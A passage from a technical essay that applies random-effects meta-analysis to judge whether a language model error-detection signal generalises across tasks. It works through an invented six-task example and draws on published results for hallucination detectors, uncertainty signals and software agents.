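The ordinary standard error of the average is √(1/Σ*w*ᵢ). Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval that is often too narrow, because the calculation treats the estimate of τ² as exact. The Hartung–Knapp method bases the standard error on the observed scatter instead:

SE² = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − μ̂)² / ((*K* − 1)Σ*w*ᵢ).

It also replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's *t* distribution on *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.57 for six tasks. In *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, Brini and Leung (2026) recommend this method over the DerSimonian–Laird interval that many programs produce by default.

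The interval for the average narrows as the number of tasks grows, however much the tasks differ. A developer who wants to know about the next task needs the prediction interval:

μ̂ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²).

The term τ² covers the spread of tasks around the average, and SE² covers the uncertainty about the average. Adding tasks shrinks SE² but does not change the true τ².

Statisticians disagree about the value of *t*. Higgins and colleagues, who proposed the interval in 2009, chose *K* − 2 degrees of freedom as a compromise that still works with three studies. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes that choice as ad hoc, and other versions use *K* − 1. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found that common programs also have different defaults. The R package metafor,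 for example, uses the normal distribution by default. Analysts who report a prediction interval should therefore state how they calculated it.

### A worked example with six tasks

The table gives invented results for one signal on six tasks. The effect size is the logistic slope, with a standard error of 0.10 in every task. The AUROCs follow from the slopes if the signal has a standard deviation of 1 among right outputs and among wrong outputs in every task.

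| Task | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Science questions | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Summarisation | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Code | −0.10 | 0.47 |

The average slope is 0.65. The squared distances from it add up to 1.135, and dividing by the sampling variance of 0.01 gives a Q of 113.5. If the tasks had equal slopes, Q would typically be about 5. I² is 108.5 / 113.5, or 95.6%.

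Because the standard errors are equal, τ² is the variance of the observed slopes minus the sampling variance. The six slopes have a variance of 1.135 / 5 = 0.227 and the sampling variance is 0.01, so τ² is 0.217 and τ is 0.47. REML gives the same answer here, and would differ only if some slopes were more precise than others.

The standard error of the average is √(0.227 / 6), or 0.19, and the Hartung–Knapp interval runs from 0.15 to 1.15. Had the developer assumed that all six tasks share one slope, the interval would have been 0.57 to 0.73, which is far too confident. The prediction interval is much wider than either:

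| Multiplier | 95% prediction interval for the next slope |
|---|---|
| *t* on 5 degrees of freedom (2.57) | −0.65 to 1.95 |
| *t* on 4 degrees of freedom (2.78) | −0.75 to 2.05 |
| Normal distribution (1.96) | −0.34 to 1.64 |

The interval for the mean lies above zero, so the signal works on average, but it may be useless or reversed on the next task. Converted to AUROC, the first prediction interval runs from 0.32 to 0.92. Under the same *t* distribution, the next task has about a 13% chance of a negative slope and about a 39% chance of a slope below 0.5 (an AUROC below 0.64).

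A single monitor with a slope of 0.65 would also be wrong on some of the developer's existing tasks. On trivia, it would react too weakly to the signal. On code, it would report a rising risk of error as the signal rose, although the data show no such increase. The slope for code is only one standard error below zero, so the developer cannot conclude that the risk falls as the signal rises. Grouping the tasks might explain part of the spread in slopes, but six tasks provide little data for testing an explanation.

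The developer can repeat the calculation for the logit AUROC and for the intercept. If τ² is large for the intercept and small for the slope, the tasks differ mainly in their risk of error at a given score, and recalibration can correct that difference.

An estimate of τ² also determines how far partial pooling should move each task towards the average. Higgins and colleagues give the formula

adjusted effect = λμ̂ + (1 − λ)*y*ᵢ, with λ = *s*ᵢ² / (*s*ᵢ² + τ²).

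For code, λ is 0.04 and the slope moves from −0.10 to −0.07. If the developer had labelled so few outputs that the standard error was 0.50, λ would be 0.54 and the same observed slope would move to 0.30. If τ² were near zero, λ would be close to 1 for every task, and partial pooling would be almost the same as complete pooling.

### Why I² cannot decide

Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, advise against using I² cut-offs to decide whether or how to combine results. Many analysts read an I² of 25% as low, 50% as moderate and 75% as high, and a developer could easily turn this scale into a rule, training one monitor below 25% and separate ones above 75%. Higgins and López-López trace the scale to a 2003 article that Higgins co-wrote, which proposed the labels tentatively and only for randomised trials.

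I² depends on how many outputs the developer labels as well as on how much the tasks differ. τ² is 0.05 throughout the table. The label counts are rough and assume that half the outputs are wrong and the signal has a standard deviation of 1.

| Sampling variance | Labelled outputs per task | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 98% |

The tasks differ equally in all three rows, but a developer who followed the rule would move towards separate monitors just by labelling more data. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, simulated this effect by artificially enlarging the trials in a real meta-analysis. On average, the estimate of τ² did not change, while I² rose to nearly 100%.

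Very different sets of tasks can also have the same I². Suppose the six slopes lay ten times closer to their average, between 0.575 and 0.705, with standard errors of 0.01. Q would still be 113.5 and I² 95.6%, but the prediction interval would run from 0.52 to 0.78, so one monitor would serve such tasks well.

A low I² does not guarantee that effects are similar across studies either. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies comparing how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switch between mental tasks. I² was 22%, and the average difference was estimated at 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, clearly above zero. Yet the prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so the difference in a new study could be negligible.

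High I² values are normal in some fields. According to Higgins and López-López, the median I² was 22% in a large collection of medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, but 96.9% in 134 meta-analyses of how common a condition is. Prevalence surveys can be so large that even trivial differences between them are large compared with sampling error. Benchmarks with thousands of outputs are probably more like the surveys than the trials, so I² is likely to be high even when the tasks are similar enough to share a monitor.

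For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López obtained I² values from 47.4% to 94.2%, depending on how they estimated τ² and the typical sampling variance. Anyone comparing I² across papers needs to check that it was calculated the same way in each.

With enough labels, Q will detect differences too small to matter in practice to a monitor, but it can miss large ones when labels are few. If the six slopes in the example had standard errors of 0.50, Q would be 4.5, less than its 5 degrees of freedom, and the estimates of τ² and I² would both be zero. The data would still be compatible with a τ² as high as 1.1, so an estimate of zero can mean that there are too few labels to reveal the differences.

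### Pooling for a purpose

In the JMIR tutorial, Brini and Leung object to abandoning a meta-analysis because I² is high. They say the decision to pool should depend on whether the combined question is meaningful and what the analyst wants to learn. For example, a review could combine trials of remote care for diabetes and for chronic lung disease to estimate the broad effect of remote care, then check whether the effect differs between the diseases. They also advise against calling any value of I² low, medium or high.

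In meta-analysis, pooling means combining results in one analysis, and the random-effects model allows those results to differ. Completely pooling a monitor, by contrast, means fitting the same relationship for every task, so this guidance doesn't justify training one monitor on everything. A large τ² is a good reason to doubt a single monitor, even though it is no reason to avoid the meta-analysis.

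Rücker and colleagues hold that the decision to pool treatment estimates should depend on whether the differences between them are clinically relevant. The same principle applies to a monitor, where differences between tasks matter if they would change what an operator does with the scores. A developer might decide in advance that the monitor is worth running only on tasks where the slope is at least 0.5. The tightly clustered slopes above pass this test because their whole prediction interval lies above 0.5. The original six fail it, although I² is 95.6% in both cases. A team that only wants to know whether token entropy carries any information about errors could reasonably use the average of 0.65.

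### How many tasks the estimate needs

With only six tasks, the estimate of τ² is very uncertain. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) describes how to derive a range for τ² from the exact distribution of Q. When all standard errors equal *s*, Q / (1 + τ²/*s*²) follows a chi-square distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, this gives a 95% interval of 0.08 to 1.36 for τ², or 0.28 to 1.16 for τ. The corresponding interval for I², 89% to 99%, looks much more precise but reflects the same uncertainty about τ².

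The table shows what would happen if the developer had more or fewer tasks but the average slope, the standard errors and the estimate of τ² stayed the same. The prediction intervals use *t* on *K* − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Number of tasks | 95% interval for τ² | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 to 8.96 | −1.68 to 2.98 |
| 6 | 0.08 to 1.36 | −0.65 to 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 to 0.75 | −0.46 to 1.76 |
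| 20 | 0.12 to 0.47 | −0.35 to 1.65 |
| 50 | 0.15 to 0.34 | −0.30 to 1.60 |

Three tasks provide almost no information about τ², and the estimate becomes reasonably informative with somewhere between 10 and 20 tasks. Labelling more outputs in the same six tasks would hardly help, because sampling noise is already a small part of the spread. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, the prediction interval would still run from −0.26 to 1.56, because estimating the pooled slope more precisely does not reduce the real differences between tasks.

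The standard prediction interval can also be too narrow because it treats one estimate of τ² as the true value and relies on the *t* distribution to make up for the uncertainty. In simulations, Nagashima and colleagues found that the intervals contained the new effect much less than 95% of the time when there were few studies or the true differences were small. In the version of the example with standard errors of 0.50, the estimated τ² is zero, so the formula gives a prediction interval of 0.15 to 1.15 on 5 degrees of freedom, the same as the interval for the average. The developer would conclude that the signal works everywhere, when there are too few labels to tell.

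Two newer methods avoid relying on a single estimate of τ². Nagashima and colleagues draw many plausible values of τ² from the distribution of Q and combine each with random draws for the average and for the new task. Noma and Schwarzer do much the same, but draw the average separately for each value of τ². In simulations with 4 to 20 studies, their intervals matched or improved on the coverage of the earlier methods and were usually only slightly wider. For the six-task example, their method gives about −0.66 to 1.96, almost the same as *t* on 5 degrees of freedom. The simple formula does well here because differences between tasks are large compared with the sampling noise.

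Experts disagree on how far to trust a prediction interval from a handful of studies. Brini and Leung recommend routinely reporting one when there are about 10 or more studies, and using the method of Nagashima and colleagues when there are fewer. *Interpreting Heterogeneity in Meta-Analysis* treats intervals from fewer than 10 to 15 studies as illustrations only. Mátrai and colleagues give a good reason for caution. A 95% prediction interval contains 95% of true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, most intervals contain nearly all the true effects but some contain far fewer, and an analyst cannot tell which kind they have.

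Six studies can still support a firm conclusion if the average effect is large enough. Noma and Schwarzer reanalysed six comparisons of blood-thinning drugs with placebo or no treatment, and every method predicted that the drugs would prevent strokes in a new study. In six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, the average effect was also beneficial, but every prediction interval included the possibility of no benefit.

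A Bayesian analysis is another option when there are few tasks. The analyst states in advance which values of τ are plausible, and the prediction includes whatever uncertainty about τ remains. The starting assumption affects the result. In the study of eating disorders, Higgins and colleagues obtained a prediction interval of −0.12 to 0.84 with one common assumption and −0.008 to 0.73 with another. The assumption would probably matter more with only six tasks, so a developer should report the results under several assumptions.

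### Whether the next task resembles the others

All these intervals apply to a new task only if it is exchangeable with the tasks in the analysis, meaning that shuffling the tasks' names would not change what the developer expects their true effects to be.

Benchmark designers often make the stronger assumption of random sampling. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models support language teaching, contains 1,000 tasks and treats them as draws from a "hypothetical super-population" of such tasks. This assumption lets the designers calculate a standard error for a model's overall score, but it does not show that a teacher's next request will resemble the tasks in the benchmark.

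Hand-picked benchmarks can easily violate the condition. Researchers favour tasks with short answers that software can check, and may also choose datasets on which earlier detectors worked well. Users also ask for advice, plans and long documents. Either choice by researchers may make the slopes in the analysis higher and more alike than those in actual use, so the prediction interval would be too high and too narrow. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would narrow the interval further without making it more relevant to actual use.

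The interval of −0.65 to 1.95 is a reasonable guide to a new task's slope if the developer does not expect that slope to be higher or lower than the rest. Most people who saw the six invented slopes would expect a task in a rare programming language to behave more like code than like trivia, so the interval is centred in the wrong place for that task.

### Two uses on language models

Researchers have begun to treat tasks as studies when they analyse language models, though not yet to detect errors. The study of software agents is closer to a monitor's problem than the other two, but those two still show how the statistics behave on such data.

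In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three commercial models that return a choice or a score without writing any text. They asked the models to judge humour, helpfulness and summaries, with 1,500 pairs of texts per task. They changed details that should not matter, such as whether a text was labelled A or B, and pooled the effects across the three tasks using REML and a modified Hartung–Knapp method. The modification keeps the interval from being too narrow when the effects happen to be very similar. The table gives the results for one model, Jev, in percentage points of the probability it assigned to a text.

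| Detail | Humour | Helpfulness | Summaries | Average (95% interval) | I² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label B instead of A | 3.86 | −1.59 | −0.54 | 0.57 (−6.60 to 7.75) | 99.9% | 2.89 |
| First position | −2.25 | −2.27 | −6.11 | −3.53 (−9.03 to 1.97) | 97.2% | 2.18 |
| Endorsement by earlier readers | 13.55 | 13.71 | 12.71 | 13.35 (12.04 to 14.65) | 67.1% | 0.42 |

The label B helped a text in the humour task and hurt it in the other two, so the average effect of 0.57 does not describe any of the three. The effects of endorsements were within one percentage point of each other across the tasks, but their I² of 67.1% would count as moderate to high on the usual scale. For another model, Perplexity Decider, I² was 94.6% even though labelling a text 2 instead of 1 changed its rating by negligible amounts in the three tasks (0.01, −0.20 and −0.17 percentage points).

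Agrawal and Mamidi say that their pooled results summarise only the three tasks in the study, and prediction intervals calculated from their figures support this. Even for the consistent effect of endorsements, the interval is 11.1 to 15.6 on 2 degrees of freedom and 6.7 to 20.0 on 1. The interval for the label B rules out very little, since it runs from −13.8 to 14.9 on 2 degrees of freedom.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) used more tasks in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*. They tested GPT-5.2 on 60 kinds of scientific calculation, 12 in each of five fields, and measured how its accuracy changed when the prompt included ten solved examples. For each field, they ran a DerSimonian–Laird meta-analysis, treating each of the 12 tasks as a study.

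In economics, the examples lowered accuracy by an average of 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 19.0), with an I² of 91%. In geoscience, they raised it by an average of 13.1 points (1.0 to 25.2), with an I² of 95%. Jang and colleagues used the normal distribution for these intervals. Using a *t* distribution with 11 degrees of freedom and the same standard error would widen the geoscience interval to about −0.5 to 26.7. The evidence for an average gain is therefore weaker than their interval implies, because the wider interval includes zero.

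In chemistry, I² was also 95%, but the average change of −5.3 points could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.24). Accuracy fell by 56 points on a calculation task using the Nernst equation, which relates voltage to concentration, and rose by 66 points on one about the extra voltage needed to drive a reaction. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that examples make little difference in chemistry.

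The economics tasks had nearly the same I² as the chemistry tasks, but accuracy did not rise on any of them, with changes ranging from 0 to −62 points. Seven of the 12 tasks were already at 100% without examples, so their accuracy could not rise. This limit also makes the model's assumption of normally distributed true effects less plausible, because a symmetrical curve around −12.8 would include gains that were impossible on those seven tasks. Plotting the task effects before calculating anything would show both the absence of gains in economics and the opposing effects in chemistry.

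## Finding out why the signal works on some tasks and not others

A high τ² means that the tasks differ, but a developer cannot tell from it which ones differ or why. If the differences follow a property that an operator can recognise in advance, such as answer length, the developer can group tasks by it. Otherwise the developer needs labels from each task to learn how the signal behaves there.

### Differences in size and differences in sign

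Meta-analysts usually start with a forest plot, a chart with one row per study that shows the estimated effect as a point and its 95% interval as a line. The table gives the same information for the six invented tasks. Its last two columns show the results of the analysis when the developer leaves out that row's task.

| Task | Slope (95% interval) | τ² without this task | 95% prediction interval without this task |
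|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1.20 (1.00 to 1.40) | 0.183 | −0.77 to 1.85 |
| Science questions | 1.00 (0.80 to 1.20) | 0.237 | −0.91 to 2.07 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.00) | 0.267 | −0.96 to 2.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.90) | 0.273 | −0.95 to 2.23 |
| Summarisation | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | 0.237 | −0.77 to 2.21 |
| Code | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.10) | 0.105 | −0.19 to 1.79 |

Trivia and summarisation have very different slopes, but both are positive. If a monitor uses only one signal, any positive weight puts a task's outputs in the same order, so sharing a slope of 0.65 would not change the AUROC on either task. It would only make the probabilities wrong, which recalibration can correct. But if one task has a truly negative slope, no shared weight works for all the tasks, because a positive weight ranks that task's outputs the wrong way round and a negative weight does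 the same to the others.

Monitors that combine several signals are harder to share across tasks. Suppose token entropy has a slope of 1.0 on trivia and 0.2 on summaries, while disagreement between samples has a slope of 0.2 on trivia and 1.0 on summaries. All four slopes are positive, but the best mix of the two signals is different for each task.

A direction count tallies the tasks with positive and negative effects, as a quick check for sign changes. Here five tasks are positive and one, code, is negative. But the count relies on noisy estimates, and a useless signal would come out positive on about half the tasks. The interval for code includes zero, so it is fairer to say that five tasks have clearly positive slopes and code is undecided. More labels for code would show whether its slope is negative or just close to zero.

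Leaving out the code task halves τ², and no other task has nearly as much influence. That makes the code task worth examining more closely, starting with its error labels, but it doesn't justify dropping the task, since users will keep asking for code. Even without code, the prediction interval includes negative slopes.

The same check is useful within a task. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that used tools to answer exam questions. In one group of 75 failed runs, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but all of those tool-use steps came from a single long run. The average of the 75 runs' individual shares was 1.3%.

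### Testing an explanation with meta-regression

Meta-regression adds a moderator, a property of the tasks that may explain their differences, to the random-effects model:

*y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the moderator's value for task *i*, and β₁ is the change in the effect when the moderator rises by one. The variance of *u*ᵢ is now the part of τ² that the moderator leaves unexplained. The share it explains is

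R² = 1 − τ²(with moderator) / τ²(without moderator).

In the example, trivia, science, mathematics and reading comprehension have short answers, while summaries and code have long ones. Let *x* be 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one. The average slope is 0.925 for the four short-answer tasks and 0.10 for the other two, a difference of 0.825 (95% interval 0.25 to 1.40). Adding *x* lowers the unexplained τ² from 0.217 to 0.047, so answer length explains 78% of the variance.

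Grouping the tasks appears to solve much of the problem. For the four short-answer tasks, τ² is 0.039 and the prediction interval, with 3 degrees of freedom, is 0.20 to 1.65. The chance that a new short-answer task has a slope below the developer's minimum of 0.5 is about 8%, compared with 39% for a new task in the ungrouped analysis.

But the result is fragile. On 2 degrees of freedom, the other common convention, the prediction interval is −0.05 to 1.90, which includes a reversed signal. With four tasks, the data are compatible with a τ² anywhere between 0.006 and 0.67, the upper end of which is three times the estimate for all six tasks. The two long-answer tasks are too few to support any prediction, since their interval is about −4.1 to 4.3 even on the convention that gives narrower intervals.

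The larger problem is that the developer may have chosen the groups after seeing the slopes. The two tasks with long answers have the two lowest slopes. There are 15 ways to pick two tasks out of six, so if the developer had written down this grouping beforehand, the chance of such a clean split by luck would be 1 in 15. But a clean split was guaranteed if the developer looked at the slopes first and then searched for something the two lowest had in common. Splitting six values into a top four and a bottom two leaves 58% less variance within the groups, even when the values are spaced as one would expect from a single bell curve.

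Other explanations also fit the same six numbers. For example, a moderator that separates trivia and science, which mainly test recall, from the other four tasks would explain 44% of τ². A developer who tried several groupings and reported only the best would overstate what is known. Developers should therefore choose a few moderators and write them down before the analysis, and they should test any grouping found in the results on new tasks.

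### Evidence from 126 software agents

The closest precedent for this whole procedure is Ma and colleagues' study of software agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a framework, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Other researchers had proposed rules for recognising a run that is going well, usually based on runs from one framework or a few similar ones. Ma and colleagues tested whether such rules hold across 43 frameworks, using 64,380 public runs on 500 real bug reports from Python projects.

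For each of the 126 configurations, or pairings of a model with a framework, and each feature of a run, such as its number of turns, they calculated a rank-biserial correlation:

*r* = 1 − 2*U* / (*n*₁*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of successful and failed runs, and *U* counts the pairs in which the successful run has the higher value. A positive *r* means that lower values go with success. It is an AUROC on another scale, since (1 + *r*)/2 is the AUROC of the feature as a warning of failure. Seven configurations had too few successes or failures, which left 119 for the 13 continuous features. The table shows five of these.

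| Feature of the run | Average *r* | Configurations where lower values go with success | Configurations where higher values go with success | I² | R², framework | R², model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.320 | 111 | 4 | 91.4% | 64.3% | 10.0% |
| Repetition of earlier action patterns | 0.263 | 113 | 3 | 90.3% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Share of actions spent exploring | 0.018 | 61 | 44 | 89.4% | 34.7% | 16.1% |
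| Share of actions spent testing | −0.036 | 29 | 55 | 75.7% | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Share of turns with an error message | 0.006 | 47 | 48 | 69.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |

Shorter runs succeed more often in almost every configuration, though the size of the difference varies. Error messages are associated with failure in 47 configurations and with success in 48. Ma and colleagues suggest that some agents work by making a change, seeing it fail and repairing it, so errors are a normal part of their successful runs. For other agents, errors mean that the run has gone wrong. Running a test after changing the code, which is widely recommended, is associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

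Ma and colleagues call a feature universal if I² is below 25%, moderate from 25% to 75%, and configuration-specific above that. By this measure, ten of the 13 features are configuration-specific, three are moderate and none is universal. But the number of turns is classed as configuration-specific and error messages as moderate, even though the signal from the number of turns has the same direction in 111 of 115 configurations and the signal from error messages is evenly split. Anyone choosing between these two features by I² would wrongly keep error messages, so the direction count is much more informative here.

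A feature with no relation to success in any configuration would also split about 47 to 48, because noise would determine each sign. The count therefore does depend on how precise the estimates are, although Ma and colleagues say it does not. The I² of 69.4% shows that noise cannot account for all of the variation. If a typical configuration has about 500 runs, half of them successful, that I² implies a τ of roughly 0.08 for *r*. The true AUROC of error messages as a warning of failure would then lie between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of configurations. The reversal is probably real, but error messages are a weak signal in nearly every configuration. For the number of turns, the same calculation gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.82.

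To explain the variation, Ma and colleagues ran one meta-regression on the framework and another on the model family. For the number of turns, the framework explains 64% of the variance and the model family 10%. This comparison is biased towards the framework, because 43 framework labels can fit noise more easily than six family labels. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with the framework labels shuffled 2,000 times. The shuffled labels explained 33% of the variance on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of 20. The 64% is well above this, and it stays between 53% and 80% whichever framework they leave out. For error messages, the framework explains 35.5% of the variance, which is no better than chance. So the framework helps to explain how strongly the number of turns predicts failure, but Ma and colleagues do not explain why the error-message signal changes direction.

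Seven of the 13 features pass the shuffling test. Even for these, the apparent effect of the framework may come from something else. Most frameworks appear with only one model family, and each combines its own prompt, tools and limits on run length. Agents also solve different subsets of the bug reports, so differences in difficulty could produce some of the reversals.

### What carries over from agents to tasks

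A developer can apply the same method to tasks by calculating one effect per task, counting how many effects go in each direction, leaving out one task at a time, and comparing any moderator with shuffled labels. The shuffling test matters most when there are many labels and few tasks. If a developer sorts 12 tasks into five subject areas, the ratio of labels to tasks is about the same as the ratio of frameworks to configurations in Ma and colleagues' study, so meaningless subject areas could easily appear to explain a third of the variance.

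The findings transfer much less well. Ma and colleagues kept the benchmark fixed and varied the agents, whereas a developer usually keeps the model fixed and varies the tasks. Their features describe a finished run of many steps and do not measure the model's uncertainty. They also had 119 usable configurations, while a developer may have 20 tasks or fewer, too few to test a moderator with dozens of labels. The study makes it plausible that an uncertainty signal could reverse between tasks, but confirming this requires testing uncertainty signals directly.

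### The same detectors on many tasks

The widest comparison of this kind is *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and four language models, using the same prompts, sampled answers and automated judge throughout. The table gives AUROCs on two Llama 3 models for three signals that need no training. Perplexity is the length-adjusted token probability, and self-evaluation is a version of P(True).

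| Type of task | Perplexity, 8B | Perplexity, 3B | Self-evaluation, 8B | Self-evaluation, 3B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Semantic entropy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.660 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.708 | 0.621 | 0.730 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.603 |
| Summarisation | 0.644 | 0.579 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.521 | 0.561 |
| Mathematics | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.798 | 0.758 | 0.509 | 0.516 |
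| Scientific theorems | 0.645 | 0.513 | 0.659 | 0.577 | 0.613 | 0.527 |
| Code | 0.638 | 0.544 | 0.687 | 0.774 | 0.666 | 0.577 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.832 | 0.658 | 0.629 | 0.596 | 0.602 | 0.632 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.692 | 0.791 | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.648 | 0.764 |

No type of task is easy or hard for every signal. The 3B model's perplexity works best on multilingual questions, where self-evaluation is close to guessing for both models. On code, the 3B model's perplexity is barely useful but its self-evaluation is good. A moderator therefore has to be tested separately for each signal, and a grouping of tasks that suits token probabilities may not suit self-evaluation.

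How well the signal works depends on the experimental set-up as well as the task. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.509 on mathematics here, but Kang and colleagues obtained 0.699 for a similar Llama model on school-level problems. A developer who collects effect sizes from several papers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between tasks.

These results are better evidence of how strong each signal is than of its direction. Li and colleagues report more than 500 AUROCs by task type, and none is below 0.5, though many are within a few hundredths of it. Weak signals should sometimes fall below 0.5 by chance, so the direction of some scores may have been reversed to fit the data. For Qwen3 8B, two different signals also have identical AUROCs on four of the eight task types. This looks like a copying error, so the table above leaves out the Qwen models.

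### Recall and reasoning

A common suggestion is that uncertainty signals work when the model has to recall a fact and fail when it has to reason. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, tested this on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They measured the entropy of the model's answer token and used a large model to label whether each question needed complex reasoning.

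| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| All that need no complex reasoning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| All that need complex reasoning | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Sychev and colleagues' figures support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that entropy predicts errors well when little reasoning is needed. The need for reasoning changes the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.07, while the gap between the best and worst subjects is 0.16 to 0.23. Law has the lowest AUROC for two of the four models, though it does not obviously require calculation.

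Their results for Phi-4 are detailed enough for a rough meta-analysis that treats subjects as tasks. Assuming half the answers in each subject are wrong, τ is about 0.05 on the AUROC scale, I² is 87%, and the 95% prediction interval for another subject is 0.49 to 0.72. Five subjects rely heavily on calculation: mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science. For Phi-4, the average AUROC is 0.60 in these subjects and 0.61 in the other nine, so reliance on calculation explains almost none of the variation between subjects. For Mistral, the averages are 0.48 in the calculation-heavy subjects and 0.57 in the others.

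Mistral also has an AUROC of 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering. With roughly 1,000 to 1,300 questions in each subject, 0.44 is about three standard errors below 0.5, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. None of the other three models shows it. A developer who replaces the model behind a monitor therefore needs to repeat the analysis, because a moderator that mattered for the old model may not matter for the new one.

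Some signals work better when a task has many steps. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, asked small models to answer a question and then check the answer, and measured how much the checked answers differed from the first ones. This measure identified difficult questions with an AUROC of 0.837 on school maths, where a model can find and correct a mistake in its working. The AUROC was 0.552 on multiple-choice commonsense questions, which leave little working to check.

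The entropy of the checked answers did even better, with AUROCs of 0.868 to 0.955 on three datasets. This is partly due to how Guo and colleagues defined difficulty. They called a question difficult if the model got it right in fewer than 70% of 32 attempts, and a model that often gets a question wrong also tends to give varied answers to it. These AUROCs measure how well the signals identify difficult questions, so they are not directly comparable with AUROCs for identifying individual wrong answers.

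### Several valid answers, or an unclear question

A question with several valid answers raises a model's uncertainty if the model can produce all of them. A model asked to name a desert animal may divide its probability evenly among camel, scorpion, jackal and gecko, all of which are right. The entropy is 2 bits, the same as when a model divides its probability evenly among four guesses at a minor poet's birthplace.

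Datasets with different kinds of questions usually also differ in subject and answer length, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the kind of question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this problem by using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single valid answer, one has several, and one lacks a detail the model needs, so the right response is to ask for clarification. The table gives results for three of the 16 methods, averaged over five models. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the operator discards answers at random and 1 if the operator discards them in the best possible order.

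| Signal | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods do worse on average when a question has several valid answers, but their average scores remain positive. The number of valid answers therefore seems to affect the strength of the signal more than its direction. This factor is practical to use because a developer can often tell from the task's instructions whether more than one answer will count as right. However, the effect varies by model. Four of the methods did slightly better on questions with several answers for Llama 3.1 8B, and seven did for Qwen 2.5 14B.

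Unclear questions cause the opposite problem. The models almost never output a clarifying question. They answer one interpretation confidently, with lower uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers. A developer could not measure this by treating unclear questions as a separate task, because an AUROC needs both right and wrong outputs, and almost all of these are wrong. The effect only shows up when unclear questions are mixed with clear ones, which is also how an operator usually receives them. The operator would have to recognise an unclear question before applying a different rule to it.

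### Errors the model repeats with confidence

Errors on unclear questions belong to a wider class in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time and assigns it a high probability. Uncertainty signals usually miss such errors, and on questions that no one can answer, the signals can reverse, so that lower uncertainty goes with more errors.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested 15 uncertainty scores on 500 unanswerable questions. GPT-4o invented an answer to 90.6% of them. Thirteen scores had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that by those scores GPT-4o tended to be more confident when it made something up than when it responded appropriately. The AUROC for P(True) fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331 on these questions. The lower figure is noisy because only about 47 responses were acceptable, but it is still roughly four standard errors below chance.

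This is the clearest case in which a shared weight would fail. The two AUROCs convert to standardised mean differences of about 0.64 and −0.62. A monitor trained on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs from both tasks, with the signal centred within each task, would learn a weight close to zero and be useless on both.

What counts as an error also differs between the two tasks. A confident answer to a trivia question may well be right, but any definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, and the right response is to decline. Some of the reversal may come from this difference, and it might also appear on other tasks where declining is often right. A developer can tell from a task's specification whether declining is often right, so this is a good moderator to write down in advance. The size of the effect depends on the model, though. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) on the same questions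 was 0.510, about the same as guessing.

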